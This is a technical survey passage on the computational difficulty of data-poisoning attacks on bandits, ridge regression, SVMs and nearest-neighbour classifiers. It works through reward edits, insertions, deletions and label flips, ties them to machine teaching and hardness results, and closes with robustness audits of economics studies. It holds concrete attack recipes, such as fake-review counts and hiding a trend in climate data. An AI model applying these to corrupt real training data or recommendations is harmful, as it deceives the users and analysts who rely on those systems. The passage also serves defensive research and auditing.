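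An exploration bonus breaks one of the ties. Every inserted record lowers its arm's bonus, which helps the attacker if the record is added to the rival arm and hurts if it is added to the target. With α = 0.5, inserting one click and two zeros puts the target ahead, 0.75 to 0.70, but two clicks and one zero still produce a tie.

An attacker who can choose the context needs fewer records. A zero-reward record with context x₀ adds x₀² to the denominator of the rival's estimate and nothing to the numerator, so one record at context 2.24 has about the same effect as five at context 1. It lowers the rival's estimate to 3/(4 + 5.02) ≈ 0.33. One click at context −1.2 lowers it by about as much, because a reward at a negative context reduces the arm's estimated reward at positive contexts.

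For contexts of any length, the Sherman–Morrison formula gives an arm's weights after one insertion (x₀, y₀):

new θ = θ + V⁻¹x₀(y₀ − x₀ᵀθ) / (1 + x₀ᵀV⁻¹x₀).

The new record shifts the weights in proportion to the difference between its reward y₀ and what the model would have predicted. The formula multiplies the new context x₀ by itself and by y₀, which makes the problem non-convex, but it is still solvable for a single record. Li and colleagues limit the combined length of x₀ and y₀ and ask how far one record can move one coefficient. A change of variables turns this into a quadratic problem whose optimum they can write down from a single eigenvector. The solution also applies to ridge regression and, if there is no bonus, to a bandit's estimate at x*. They also consider an attacker who wants to leave the other coefficients unchanged. This leads to fourth-degree polynomials, which they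 handle with a sequence of convex approximations.

In the five-record log, an inserted rival record works if x₀² − 3x₀y₀ ≥ 5. The smallest x₀² + y₀² that satisfies this is 5 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (1, −1.5) and (−1.5, 0). That eigenvalue is 2.08, so the minimum is 2.40. Two records achieve this minimum, one with context −1.26 and reward 0.91, and the other with both signs reversed. The record halfway between them, with context 0 and reward 0, has no effect.

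Without limits on the values, an insertion attack is easy to compute. A target record with context 0.01 and reward 126 lifts the target's estimate to (1 + 1.26)/3.0001 ≈ 0.75, just above the rival's. In general, to shift an arm's weights by any list d, the attacker can insert one record whose context points along Vd and choose the reward to set the size of the shift. A tiny context leaves the bonus almost unchanged. If the goal is to insert as few records as possible, the optimum is 1, and the attacker can find it without a search.

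The difficulty of this attack therefore comes from limits on plausible values. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes how to teach a ridge learner a single weight θ* with one record. At context x₁, the record needs the reward θ*x₁ + λθ*/x₁, where the second term offsets the ridge penalty's pull towards zero. With λ = 1 and a positive θ*, the smallest reward that works is 2θ*, at x₁ = 1. If rewards can't exceed 1, one record can't give an arm with no other records a weight above 0.5.

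On many websites an attacker can create fake users but can't alter what real users did. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation for bandits without contexts. Fake records must have rewards in the system's normal range, such as one to five stars, since the system might filter out anything else. But a fake user can rate any arm, including one the bandit didn't choose.

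If a rival has N genuine records with average reward m, and the lowest permitted reward is r_min, then bringing the average down to ℓ takes

n ≥ N(m − ℓ)/(ℓ − r_min)

fake records. For a restaurant with 200 reviews and an average of 4.5 stars, an attacker needs 150 one-star reviews to bring it down to 3 stars and 1,200 to bring it down to 1.5. No number of fake reviews brings it to 1. Zeng and colleagues therefore assume that the lowest permitted reward is some distance below the target arm's true average. Their attack also relies on the bandit's own behaviour. An arm that has many records and a poor average has a low score and a small bonus, so the algorithm hardly ever tries it again, and one batch of fake records can last for a very long time.

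Insertions interact, so placing several well is harder than placing one. One example is the learned index, a database index that uses a regression line to predict where a key sits in a sorted list. Inserting a key raises the rank of every larger key by one, so a few malicious keys can increase the prediction error and slow down searches. Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) proved in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* that the most damaging single key always lies right next to an existing one, so with n keys there are fewer than 2n places to check.

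A greedy attack inserts several keys by repeatedly adding the most damaging one. For the keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it inserts 12 and then 10, but the most damaging pair is 37 and 38. An exact search has to consider clusters of inserted keys, and the number of candidates grows combinatorially. The formula of Sato and colleagues gives about 4 × 10¹³ candidates for 50 keys and 10 insertions. In 3,000 cases small enough to solve exactly, the greedy attack still achieved at least 93% of the maximum error. Sato and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the error that any attack could cause, which was at most 9.2% above the true maximum in those cases.

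For larger regression models, attackers often use gradient methods, which start with some inserted records and improve them step by step. Earlier attacks of this kind on classifiers fixed each new record's label at the start. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) adjusts the response and the features together, and reports that this made attacks on regression significantly stronger. Adjusting both gives the attacker more freedom but reintroduces the products of x₀ and y₀ from the Sherman–Morrison formula.

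### Deleting records

To describe deletion, give each record a weight wᵢ that is 1 if the attacker keeps the record and 0 otherwise. The arm's new weights θ solve

Σwᵢxᵢ(xᵢᵀθ − yᵢ) + λθ = 0, with each wᵢ equal to 0 or 1.

There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to choose which of the log's five records to delete. Seven of them make the target win, and the smallest delete three records. The attacker can delete all three rival records, which leaves the rival at 0 and the target at 1/3, or delete the target's zero and any two rival records, which leaves each arm with a single click and an estimate of 0.5.

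The effect of a deletion depends on what else the attacker deletes. Removing three of the rival's records one by one lowers its estimate from 0.75 to 0.67, then to 0.50 and then to 0, which are drops of about 0.08, 0.17 and 0.50. Adding up the effects of deleting each record alone would badly underestimate the effect of deleting all three.

Allowing fractional deletions, such as half a record, instead of yes-or-no choices doesn't simplify this problem as it did for clicks. The relaxed click problem was convex, but this one isn't, because the equation above still multiplies the weights wᵢ by the unknown θ. In the example, the attacker could produce a tie by deleting the target's zero and two rival records, or by deleting 2.5 rival records and leaving the target's records alone. The average of these two attacks deletes half of the target's zero and 2.25 rival records. It fails because it leaves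 the target at 0.40 and the rival at 0.43.

The relaxed problem, if it can be solved, still gives a lower bound on the number of deletions the attacker needs. Its minimum here is 2.5, so the attacker must delete at least three records.

Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, study the same structure to find how many records a researcher would have to drop to change the sign of a regression coefficient. Trying every subset takes time exponential in the number of records. The fractional version, which allows records to be partly dropped, is non-convex, but it becomes a linear program once the model's parameters are fixed. A model with three features has only a few parameters, even if the dataset has thousands of records, so it makes sense to search over the parameters instead of the subsets.

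Moitra and Rohatgi organise the search by dividing the parameter space into regions where every record's prediction error keeps the same sign. Within a region, they replace each weight with the product of the weight and the error, which makes the constraints linear. The objective stays nonlinear, but dividing the regions more finely makes a linear approximation accurate. For a fixed number of features, the running time is polynomial in the number of records. The exponent grows with the number of features, and they show that some growth is unavoidable under a standard complexity assumption.

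Another approach keeps the 0/1 weights and gives the products to an exact solver. If θ lies between L and U, then p = wθ satisfies

Lw ≤ p ≤ Uw and θ − U(1 − w) ≤ p ≤ θ − L(1 − w).

These are the McCormick inequalities. If w is 0, they force p to be 0, and if w is 1, they force p to equal θ. For fractional w, they allow a range of values for p, which shrinks as the range from L to U narrows. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, use a solver that repeatedly divides the possible values into smaller ranges and computes such bounds for each. They found that the solver usually reached good solutions faster with fractional weights. Treating every partly deleted record as fully deleted then gave a valid deletion set, which they checked by running the regression again.

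Some deletion problems can be solved by sorting. Freund and Hopkins consider a regression with one yes-or-no feature, such as whether a person received a loan. If the estimated effect is positive and a fixed number of people will be deleted from each group, the best choice is to delete those with the highest outcomes among people who got the loan and those with the lowest among people who didn't. Their algorithm finds the exact minimum in time proportional to n log n for n records.

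The same idea works on the news site with two kinds of visitor. Once the attacker chooses how many politics readers to delete for an article, the bonus is fixed and only the number of remaining clicks matters. Among the 123 politics readers in that log, those who saw the same article and reacted the same way are interchangeable, so the attacker need only compare 16 × 85 × 3 × 23 = 93,840 combinations of counts instead of about 10³⁷ deletion sets. Relabelling visitors is manageable for the same reason. But when contexts are lists of precise measurements, hardly any two records are alike, so this shortcut no longer works.

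Deletion also raises an arm's exploration bonus, which can change the attacker's strategy. With α = 2, the rival in the five-record log scores 1.75 and the target 1.49. Deleting all three rival records now raises the rival's score to 2, the score of an arm with no records. Deleting the target's zero is enough on its own, because it raises the target's score to 0.5 + 2/√2 ≈ 1.91. Part of this increase comes from the better average, but the bonus alone rises by 0.26, as much as the original gap between the arms.

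### Combining powers

In the example, with contexts of 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker needs two replacements, each a deletion plus an insertion. Replacing the target's zero-reward record with a click, and one of the rival's clicks with a zero-reward record, puts the target's estimate ahead of the rival's, 0.67 to 0.50. If the attacker can also choose the context, one replacement is enough. Replacing a rival click with a zero-reward record at context 1.74 lowers the rival's estimate to 2/(3 + 3.03) ≈ 0.33.

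Two replacements require fewer changes than three deletions or three insertions if each replacement counts as one altered record. If each counts as a deletion plus an insertion, the two replacements total four changes, and the attacker would do better with three deletions.

If costs are measured consistently, giving an attacker more powers can never raise the minimum cost of an attack, because every earlier attack is still available at the same cost. In the five-record log, editing rewards alone has a minimum squared cost of 0.42. An attacker who can also edit contexts can raise each target reward by 0.28, lower each rival reward by 0.21, and change the contexts to 0.82 and 1.09 for the target and 1.10 for the rival. The target then wins by 0.568 to 0.563, at a squared cost of 0.36. This attack lengthens the rival's contexts, whereas the minimum-cost attack on contexts alone shortened them.

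Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, build the common measure into their definition of cost. Their attacker can change both the rewards and the transition probabilities. For every state and action, the cost is

C_r × (change in reward) + C_p × (total change in transition probabilities),

and a norm combines these amounts into one number. If C_p becomes extremely large, the attacker will edit only rewards, and if C_r does, only transitions. Attacks with a single power are thus limiting cases of the joint attack, and in their experiments the joint attack was more cost-effective.

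This attack is harder to optimise than reward editing. The value of an action includes the term γΣP(s′|s, a)V(s′), which multiplies the probability of each next state by the value of being there. When both factors can change, the constraints contain products of unknowns. The products vanish if the attacker leaves the target policy's own actions alone and tampers only with the alternatives. The values V under the target policy are then constants, and the attacker only has to ensure that

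R(s, a) + γΣP(s′|s, a)V(s′) ≤ V(s) − ε

for every alternative action. This is linear in the rewards and probabilities that the attacker edits. The restriction restores convexity but may rule out cheaper attacks.

Allowing another type of edit can also make the optimal attack easier to find. Suppose an attacker wants to change as few records as possible. If the attacker can only delete records, finding the smallest attack may require a long search. Once the attacker can also insert records with arbitrary values, one insertion is always enough, so no search is needed.

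If the exact problem for a realistic attacker is too hard, defenders can analyse a stronger attacker whose problem is easier. The stronger attacker's minimum cost is a lower bound on the realistic attacker's cost. The 2.5 deletions of the relaxed problem above are such a bound. But if the attacker is too strong, the bound is useless, as with the unlimited insertions that always cost 1.

The table compares the powers for a bandit with one target context. The last column refers to the five-record log without an exploration bonus.

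| Power | What the attacker chooses | Type of problem | What makes it tractable | Cheapest attack in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit rewards | A real number for each record | Convex | Nothing further needed; for clicks, sorting by influence | Squared cost 0.42, or two flipped clicks |
| Edit contexts | A list of numbers for each record | Non-convex | Few kinds of context; alternating steps find local solutions | Squared cost 2.29 |
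| Insert records, with number, arms and contexts fixed | Rewards of the new records | Convex | Nothing further needed | Not applicable until the number and arms are chosen |
| Insert records freely | Number, arms, contexts and rewards | Non-convex and combinatorial | A formula for one record without a bonus; trivial if values have no limits | Three records at context 1, or one at context 2.24 |
| Delete records | Keep or delete, for each record | Combinatorial, and still non-convex with fractions | Few features; many identical records; sorting in special cases | Three deletions |
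| Combine powers | Any mixture of the above | Usually non-convex or combinatorial | Restrictions that remove products of unknowns; sometimes an unlimited extra power | Two replacements at context 1, or one at context 1.74 |

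## Machine teaching and proofs of computational hardness

A problem can be non-convex or combinatorial and still be easy to solve. Computing a single eigenvector gives the best record to insert into a bandit's log, and sorting gives the best clicks to flip. To prove that a problem is hard, researchers use a reduction, which translates every instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one. Several of the reductions that matter for data poisoning come from machine teaching, a field that Ma and colleagues pointed to at the end of their bandit paper.

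### Teaching with chosen examples

Zhu and colleagues write the general machine-teaching problem as

minimise TeachingRisk(θ) + η · TeachingCost(D) subject to θ = the model the learner trains on D.

The teacher knows which model the learner should end up with, but can influence the learner only through the dataset D. The teaching risk measures how far the trained model falls short of the goal. The teaching cost might be the number of examples, and η sets how much weight it gets. A teacher can also cap the risk and minimise the cost, as in the bandit attack, or cap the cost and minimise the risk.

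The simplest example in the overview is a learner finding a threshold. Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is negative below some point, say 0.3, and positive from there upwards. A passive learner receives random labelled inputs. With n examples, neighbouring inputs are about 1/n apart, so locating the threshold to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. An active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled and can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about 10. A teacher who knows the threshold needs only two, such as a negative example at 0.2995 and a positive one at 0.3005. Any threshold that fits both is within 0.001 of the right one, and the teacher can increase the precision by moving the two examples closer together.

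Mathematically, a data-poisoning attacker is a teacher with a harmful goal. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a spammer who sends a filter emails designed to shift its threshold so that certain spam gets through. Such an attacker can label examples falsely, but usually has to contend with existing genuine data. Suppose the learner has 1,000 evenly spread genuine examples and picks the threshold that makes the fewest errors on its training data. If an attacker wants to move the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6, about 300 genuine positive examples lie between the two. The attacker can succeed by inserting 301 negative examples just below 0.6. Flipping the labels of the positive examples just below 0.6 takes only 151 changes, because each flip removes an error from the new threshold and adds one to the old. Deleting all 300 examples leaves a gap in which every threshold fits equally well, so the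 result depends on how the learner breaks ties.

The teacher also has to know the learner well. In one of the overview's examples, a teacher wants a ridge learner to learn a weight of 1. The teacher assumes that λ = 1 and supplies a single record with context 1 and reward 2. If λ is actually 2, the learner ends up with a weight of 2/3.

### Finding the smallest teaching set

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a learner that knows only that the right rule is on a given list. A set of labelled examples teaches a rule if no other rule on the list fits all of them. The *teaching dimension* of the list is the fewest examples that suffice to teach its hardest rule. Because the examples must work for every learner that chooses a rule fitting them, the teacher and learner can't rely on a code agreed in advance.

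Some rules can be taught with few examples. A rule that accepts everything inside a box in d dimensions takes 2 + 2d examples, so a rule that combines an age range with an income range takes six. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive examples and a point just outside each of the 2d faces as negative ones. Other simple rules can require many examples. Suppose a reader either likes every article on a site or dislikes exactly one. A single dislike identifies a reader of the second kind, but to establish that a reader likes everything, the teacher must show every article.

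Finding the smallest teaching set for a particular rule is a *set-cover* problem. Each example rules out the rules that label it incorrectly, and the teacher wants to rule out every wrong rule with as few examples as possible. Say there are six wrong rules. Example A rules out rules 1, 2 and 3, example B rules out 4, 5 and 6, and example C rules out 1, 2, 4 and 5. A and B are enough. A greedy teacher, who always picks the example that rules out the most remaining rules, starts with C and then needs both A and B.

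The hardness proof translates in the other direction, from set cover to teaching. In a set-cover problem, the goal is to find the fewest sets, from a given collection, that together contain every item. The corresponding teaching problem has one example for each set and one wrong rule for each item. The target rule labels every example negative, and each wrong rule labels an example positive exactly when the example's set contains the rule's item. A group of negative examples rules out every wrong rule exactly when the corresponding sets cover every item, so the smallest teaching set gives the smallest cover. Set cover is NP-hard even if no set has more than three items, so Goldman and Kearns conclude that finding an optimal teaching set is NP-hard even if each example is positive under at most three rules.

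The greedy method uses a number of examples within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. With 1,000 wrong rules, it uses at most about 7.5 times the minimum.

The reduction uses arbitrary lists of rules. Goldman and Kearns left open whether the teacher's task is also hard for classes with a compact mathematical form, like those of real classifiers. In *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability*, Servedio (2001) found that the task can be NP-hard for one natural class, the intersections of two halfspaces. A halfspace is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so these rules accept a point if it lies on the right side of both boundaries.

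These results apply most directly to an attacker who inserts records from a limited supply. An attacker who can invent any record needs only one, so there is no combination to search for. The difficulty also depends on how precise the goal is. Zhu and colleagues mention that simple teaching problems also include *subset sum*, another NP-hard problem. For example, suppose a learner estimates an average, and a teacher must choose numbers from a fixed pool to make that average exactly 0. The teacher has to find numbers in the pool that add up to 0, which can take a very long search. If the average only has to be 0 or less, picking the smallest number in the pool is enough. A bandit attacker's goal is similarly loose, because the target arm's score only has to exceed the others.

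### Replacing the learner with its optimality conditions

An attacker who can change continuous values can also use calculus. In *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, Mei and Zhu (2015) write the attack as a bilevel problem, then reduce it to a single level by replacing the inner training problem with its Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. This works when training is a well-behaved convex problem, because a model then solves it exactly when it satisfies those conditions. Without constraints, the KKT conditions reduce to the zero-gradient condition that Costa and colleagues used for logistic regression. With constraints, they also include a *multiplier* for each constraint, which measures how strongly that constraint affects the solution.

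To improve the attack, the attacker needs to know how the trained model would respond to a small change in the data. There may be no formula for the model θ, but the conditions have the form f(D, θ) = 0 and must still hold after the change. The implicit function theorem then gives

∂θ/∂D = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ (∂f/∂D),

as long as the inverse exists. (With constraints, θ here includes the multipliers.) The attacker uses this to calculate which direction reduces the attack objective fastest, changes the data a little in that direction, retrains the model and repeats.

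In the five-record log, an arm's weight satisfies Σxᵢ(xᵢθ − yᵢ) + θ = 0, so the formula gives

∂θ/∂xⱼ = (yⱼ − 2xⱼθ) / (1 + Σxᵢ²).

For each of the rival's records, this is (1 − 1.5)/4 = −0.125. Making a rival context slightly longer lowers the rival's estimate, so the gradient method stretches the contexts and ends at the worse of the two local minima found earlier. Small gradient steps never reach the better one, because shrinking the rival's contexts together would raise the rival's estimate from 0.75 to 0.87 before lowering it.

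Mei and Zhu tested the method on a support vector machine (SVM) that classified 1,600 wines as good or bad from 11 measurements. An SVM is a linear classifier that penalises training examples on the wrong side of its boundary or too close to it. The attacker could change the measurements but not the labels, and wanted to make it look as if only alcohol content mattered. The gradient method did this with an effort of 370. A simpler attack, which moved each wine just far enough to fit the target model without a penalty, needed 515.

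Both attacks made large changes to the data. The paper defines effort as 0.05 times the sum of the squared changes, so an effort of 370 corresponds to a sum of 7,400, or about 4.6 per wine. This is equivalent to changing one measurement of every wine by about two standard deviations.

The second test used logistic regression on 4,601 emails, with 57 word and character frequencies for each. The attacker wanted the spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Setting its frequency to zero in every email does this with an effort of 390, but the gradient method needed only 232. It lowered the frequency of "credit" in spam and raised it in legitimate emails until the word no longer helped to tell them apart.

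These comparisons show that the method beats two simple alternatives, but not how close it came to the smallest possible effort. The method also applies only to data that can change continuously. When features are categories, such as the diagnosis codes in a patient's record, there are no small changes to make. *Manipulating Predictions over Discrete Inputs in Machine Teaching* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting problem as generally NP-hard. The paper's method uses gradients only to shortlist promising changes, then chooses among them greedily.

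Attacks that edit the responses in a linear regression are much easier to compute, as are attacks that edit a bandit's rewards. Mei and Zhu illustrate this with records of how many days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted trend falls by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wants to hide it. If the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes, an explicit formula gives the best attack. It raises each record after 1950 by 0.1 days for every year since 1950, and lowers each earlier record by 0.1 days for every year before 1950, so no record changes by more than 5 days. If the attacker instead minimizes the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single year at one end of the record by about 170 days.

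### Can an attack on features be convex?

Mei and Zhu describe their solution for the wine attack as convex and refer to a longer report with the same title, Mei and Zhu (2014), for the proof. One would expect the problem to be non-convex, because the attack changes features, which are the counterpart of a bandit's contexts.

The SVM's optimality conditions make the claim look plausible. They give the trained weights as

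w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and each multiplier αᵢ lies between 0 and C, a setting of the learner. If the multipliers were constants, the weights would be linear in the features. The attacker would then minimise a sum of squares subject to linear equations, which is a convex problem. But the multipliers depend on the data, so retraining can change them.

An example with two training points shows that this matters. The positive example is at x, the negative one is at −x, and C = 1. The SVM's weight is 2x if x is at most about 0.71, and 1/x if it is larger. Suppose x starts at 0.75, which gives a weight of 1.33, and the attacker wants a weight of 1. Moving x to either 0.5 or 1 achieves this, and the original x is halfway between the two. With effort weighted as in the wine experiment, the attacker's objective is about 0.006 at both ends and 0.056 in the middle. The objective is therefore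 not convex, because a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

The multipliers are 1 at x = 0.5, about 0.89 at x = 0.75 and 0.5 at x = 1. An attacker who fixed them at 0.89 would get a convex problem and calculate that x = 0.5625 produces a weight of 1. But retraining with that x would produce a weight of 1.125.

The convexity claim therefore can't hold for every dataset once the SVM is retrained on the edited features. It holds for the simpler problem in which the multipliers are fixed. Solving that problem could be one step of an alternating method like those of Li and colleagues and of King and colleagues. The feature-editing problem is still non-convex in general, but restricting what else can change may make part of it convex.

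### Flipping labels and adding records on a budget

In a second report from the same year, Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, take up attacks that consist of yes-or-no choices. They start with an attacker who can flip the labels of a binary classifier's training examples and has a target model h* in mind. Flipping label i costs cᵢ, and the attacker can spend at most L. Each flip also has a gain gᵢ, the amount by which it reduces the target model's loss on that example. The attacker then solves

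maximise Σgᵢ over the flipped labels, subject to Σcᵢ ≤ L.

This is the *knapsack* problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. It is NP-hard in general, but dynamic programming solves it exactly and quickly if the costs are small whole numbers. If all costs are equal, the attacker can choose the labels with the largest gains.

Mei and Zhu use a greedy method that repeatedly adds the label with the highest gain per unit of cost. They cite a guarantee that it achieves at least 1 − 1/√e of the maximum gain, or about 39%, but the rule as they print it doesn't have this guarantee. Suppose the budget is 100, one label has a gain of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a gain of 100 and a cost of 100. The greedy rule takes the first label because its ratio is better, which leaves too little budget for the second, so it achieves only 2% of the maximum. The guarantee holds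 if the method also compares the greedy result with the best single label that fits the budget and keeps the better of the two.

The omission hardly affects their experiment. They attacked classifiers trained on 699 breast-cancer records, with flipping costs between 1 and 10 and a budget of 700. Because no label costs more than 10 to flip, the greedy rule has less than 10 units left when it first reaches a label whose cost exceeds the remaining budget. It must then achieve at least 98% of the maximum, even though the problem is NP-hard in general and the rule does little more than sort.

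A more serious limitation is that the maximum is for a surrogate objective. The sum of the gains measures how well the target model fits the flipped labels, but the learner picks whichever model fits them best. Say the learner picks the rule with the fewest errors, and its current rule makes 4 errors while the attacker's target rule makes 10. Flipping two labels that both rules get wrong reduces these numbers to 2 and 8. Flipping two labels that only the target rule gets wrong changes them to 6 and 8. Both pairs of flips have the same total gain, but only the second brings the learner closer to switching. Mei and Zhu say in a footnote that their objective encourages the learner towards the target but doesn't guarantee that it will reach it.

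The attack worked reasonably well in the experiment, where the attacker wanted to reverse the sign of one feature's weight and leave the others unchanged. The distance to the target weight fell much faster than with random flips, and no other weight changed sign or moved by more than 0.2.

The other attack in the report inserts records, and its objective is exact. The victim is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new input the label of the closest training example. The attacker chooses items from a pool, labels every inserted one as positive, and tries to change as many predictions as possible. An inserted item changes the prediction for an input if the classifier previously labelled that input negative and the new item is closer to it than any existing example. Each item therefore changes the predictions in a fixed region of inputs, and a set of items changes them in the union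 of those regions. Choosing the items that change the most predictions is the *maximum coverage* problem, which is closely related to set cover and is also NP-hard.

Coverage has diminishing returns, because an item adds less when other items have already captured part of its region. Functions with this property are called submodular, and greedy methods work well on them. If the attacker can choose any k items, the greedy method captures at least 1 − 1/e of the maximum, or about 63%. At each step, adding the best k items together would remove the whole shortfall from the maximum, so at least one of them would remove at least 1/k of it. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the initial shortfall remains, which is less than 1/e. If items use different amounts of the attacker's budget, the guarantee falls to the 1 − 1/√e that Mei and Zhu cite, and it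 again requires comparing the greedy result with the best single item.

They tried this attack on a classifier that distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. The attacker inserted forty images of sevens labelled as ones, less than 1% of the training data, which changed roughly 4% of the predictions on separate test images. The method avoided unusual sevens, which have few neighbours whose predictions could be changed, and sevens from crowded regions, where correctly labelled examples were close by. On hotel reviews, 40 insertions made up about 2% of the training data and changed roughly 14% of the predictions.

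The method depends on how a nearest-neighbour classifier works. In a regression, every inserted record shifts the same weights, and two records together can have an effect that neither has even partly alone. Adding records therefore doesn't necessarily bring diminishing returns, and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Deleting records to change a coefficient

The clearest hardness result for deletions is Moitra and Rohatgi's, which covers ordinary least squares with fractional deletions. The goal is to make one chosen coefficient zero in at least one best-fitting model.

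The reduction starts from the problem of satisfying as many equations as possible in an inconsistent linear system. Equation i is vᵢᵀu = cᵢ, where u is the vector of unknowns. It becomes a regression record whose features are cᵢ followed by vᵢ and whose response is cᵢ. A model with weight 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others fits every record perfectly, so a perfect fit still exists after any deletions. The first coefficient can therefore be zero only if some weights u on the other features fit all the remaining records perfectly, which means that u satisfies the corresponding equations. The fewest deletions that allow a zero first coefficient thus leave the largest set of equations with a common solution.

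The equations u = 1, u = 1 and u = 2 become two records with features (1, 1) and response 1, and one record with features (2, 1) and response 2. Deleting the third record makes the two features identical, so the model can put all its weight on the second feature. One deletion is enough because two of the three equations agree.

Satisfying as many equations as possible takes a long time when there are many unknowns. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the widely held assumption that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. If it is true, no method can solve the deletion problem exactly for n records and d features in time n^{o(d)}, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d. With 1,000 records, a running time of nᵈ would mean a million steps for two features, 10¹⁸ for the six numbers in Yahoo's contexts and 10⁶⁰ for twenty features. For comparison,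 there are about 10³⁰¹ possible sets of deletions. The exponent in Moitra and Rohatgi's exact method grows with the cube of d, so the method is mainly of theoretical interest even for three or four features.

An auditor or attacker may only want to know whether deleting up to 1% of the records could change the sign. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) points out that this question is in general no easier than finding the smallest number of deletions that would change it. Anyone who could answer the question quickly for every percentage could find that minimum by trying one size after another.

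Approximate answers take less time to compute. Moitra and Rohatgi argue that it seldom matters whether a conclusion depends on 1% or 2% of the data, since it is fragile either way. If no model passes almost exactly through more than a small share of the records, they can estimate the minimum to within a small percentage of n in roughly nᵈ time. Under a stronger version of this condition, the dimension affects only a constant factor, and the running time grows as a fixed power of n. This is consistent with their hardness proof, because the underlying equation problem also has fast approximations of this kind.

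The usual greedy method, which deletes the most influential record, recalculates and repeats, has no such guarantee. Moitra and Rohatgi constructed datasets of 1,000 records in which a small group produced the entire effect of one feature, so deleting that group was enough to remove the effect. But the regression fitted the group almost perfectly, so each record in it had little influence alone, and the greedy method did not pick them out. When the group was small, the greedy method deleted about 30 times as many records as the new algorithm.

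The hardness proof relies on records that a model fits perfectly and on ties between models. Ridge regression always has a single solution, so the proof doesn't carry over directly to a bandit's log. It does indicate that attacks are likely to be hard to compute when the log's contexts contain many different measurements.

### Hard problems with easy instances

The hardness proofs use instances that encode set-cover problems or contradictory equations. Real data, such as a website's log, may not have this structure, so attacks on it may be easier to compute. For example, in regressions of Boston house prices on pairs of features, Moitra and Rohatgi determined the minimum number of deletions to within a factor of two in 116 of 156 cases.

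An attacker rarely needs the optimal attack to do damage. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) tried to find the 20 most damaging labels to flip among 300 training examples by checking every combination. There were more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations, and they stopped the program after it had run for a month on a 12-core workstation. Their approximate method, which allows fractional flips and alternates between two convex problems, took about three seconds on a training set of that size. In a test with 100 training examples, its 20 flips raised one SVM's error rate from 3.2% to 32.4%, while 20 random flips hardly changed it. Nobody knows how much higher the error rate would have been with the best 20 flips.

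In *Poisoning Attacks Against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio and colleagues (2012) inserted malicious points into an SVM's training data and moved them step by step in the direction that increased the classifier's error on separate data. Although the error surface is non-convex, they found that this procedure reliably reached good local maxima and significantly increased the test error.

Some approximate attacks also come with a limit on how far they are from optimal. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* gives an attack that inserts records one at a time and provably moves a convex learner towards a chosen target model. It also gives a lower bound on how many records any attack must insert to reach a given model. If an attack reaches a model with 60 records and the bound is 50, a better attack could use at most ten fewer, and the defender knows that fewer than 50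 insertions can't produce that model.

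## Exact solvers, deletion audits and certificates

The minimum number of changes an attacker needs is at most the number used in any successful attack and at least any proven lower bound. Researchers have calculated both bounds for real datasets, most often for deletions. Much of this work comes from economics and wasn't prompted by attackers. Survey teams lose track of some households and others refuse to answer, so economists want to know whether a conclusion would still hold without a few of its records.

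### Finding influential records

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) look for the small share of a study's records whose removal would change its result most. Trying every set takes too long. A study with 400 records has about a billion sets of four, and checking them all at one regression per second would take 33 years.

Their shortcut gives each record a weight, 1 if the analyst keeps it and 0 if not, and treats the estimate as a smooth function of the weights. The slope of this function with respect to one record's weight, measured on the full dataset, is that record's influence score ψᵢ. To a first approximation,

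estimate after deletions ≈ original estimate − Σψᵢ over the deleted records.

The approximation ignores interactions between records, so for any number of deletions, its best set is the records with the top-ranked scores. The analyst then reruns the regression without those records. If the conclusion changes, this proves that deleting that many records is enough to change it, even if the approximation is crude.

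One example is a trial of small business loans that covered about 16,500 households in Mexico. It estimated that access to the loans lowered profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so the true effect could easily have been zero. Removing one household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a standard error of $2.55.

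Statistically significant results could also be fragile. In Oregon, a lottery decided which low-income adults could sign up for public health insurance, and a study of more than 20,000 people found that winning improved all seven measures of health. Broderick and colleagues reversed the sign of each effect by deleting between 0.3% and 1.2% of the records. For one measure, 11 deletions made the effect insignificant. Robustness varied within a study of a Mexican cash-transfer programme. Reversing the estimated effect on poor households in the last period took 697 deletions, or 6.6% of the sample, but reversing the effect on their better-off neighbours took only 30, or 0.7%. The original study had already dropped the neighbours with the highest consumption, so trimming extreme values hadn't made that result robust.

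What matters most is the ratio of signal to noise. Let Δ be the change in the estimate that would overturn the conclusion, and let σ be the standard error multiplied by √N, where N is the number of records. To a first approximation, deleting a share α of the records can overturn the conclusion if

Δ/σ ≤ T(α),

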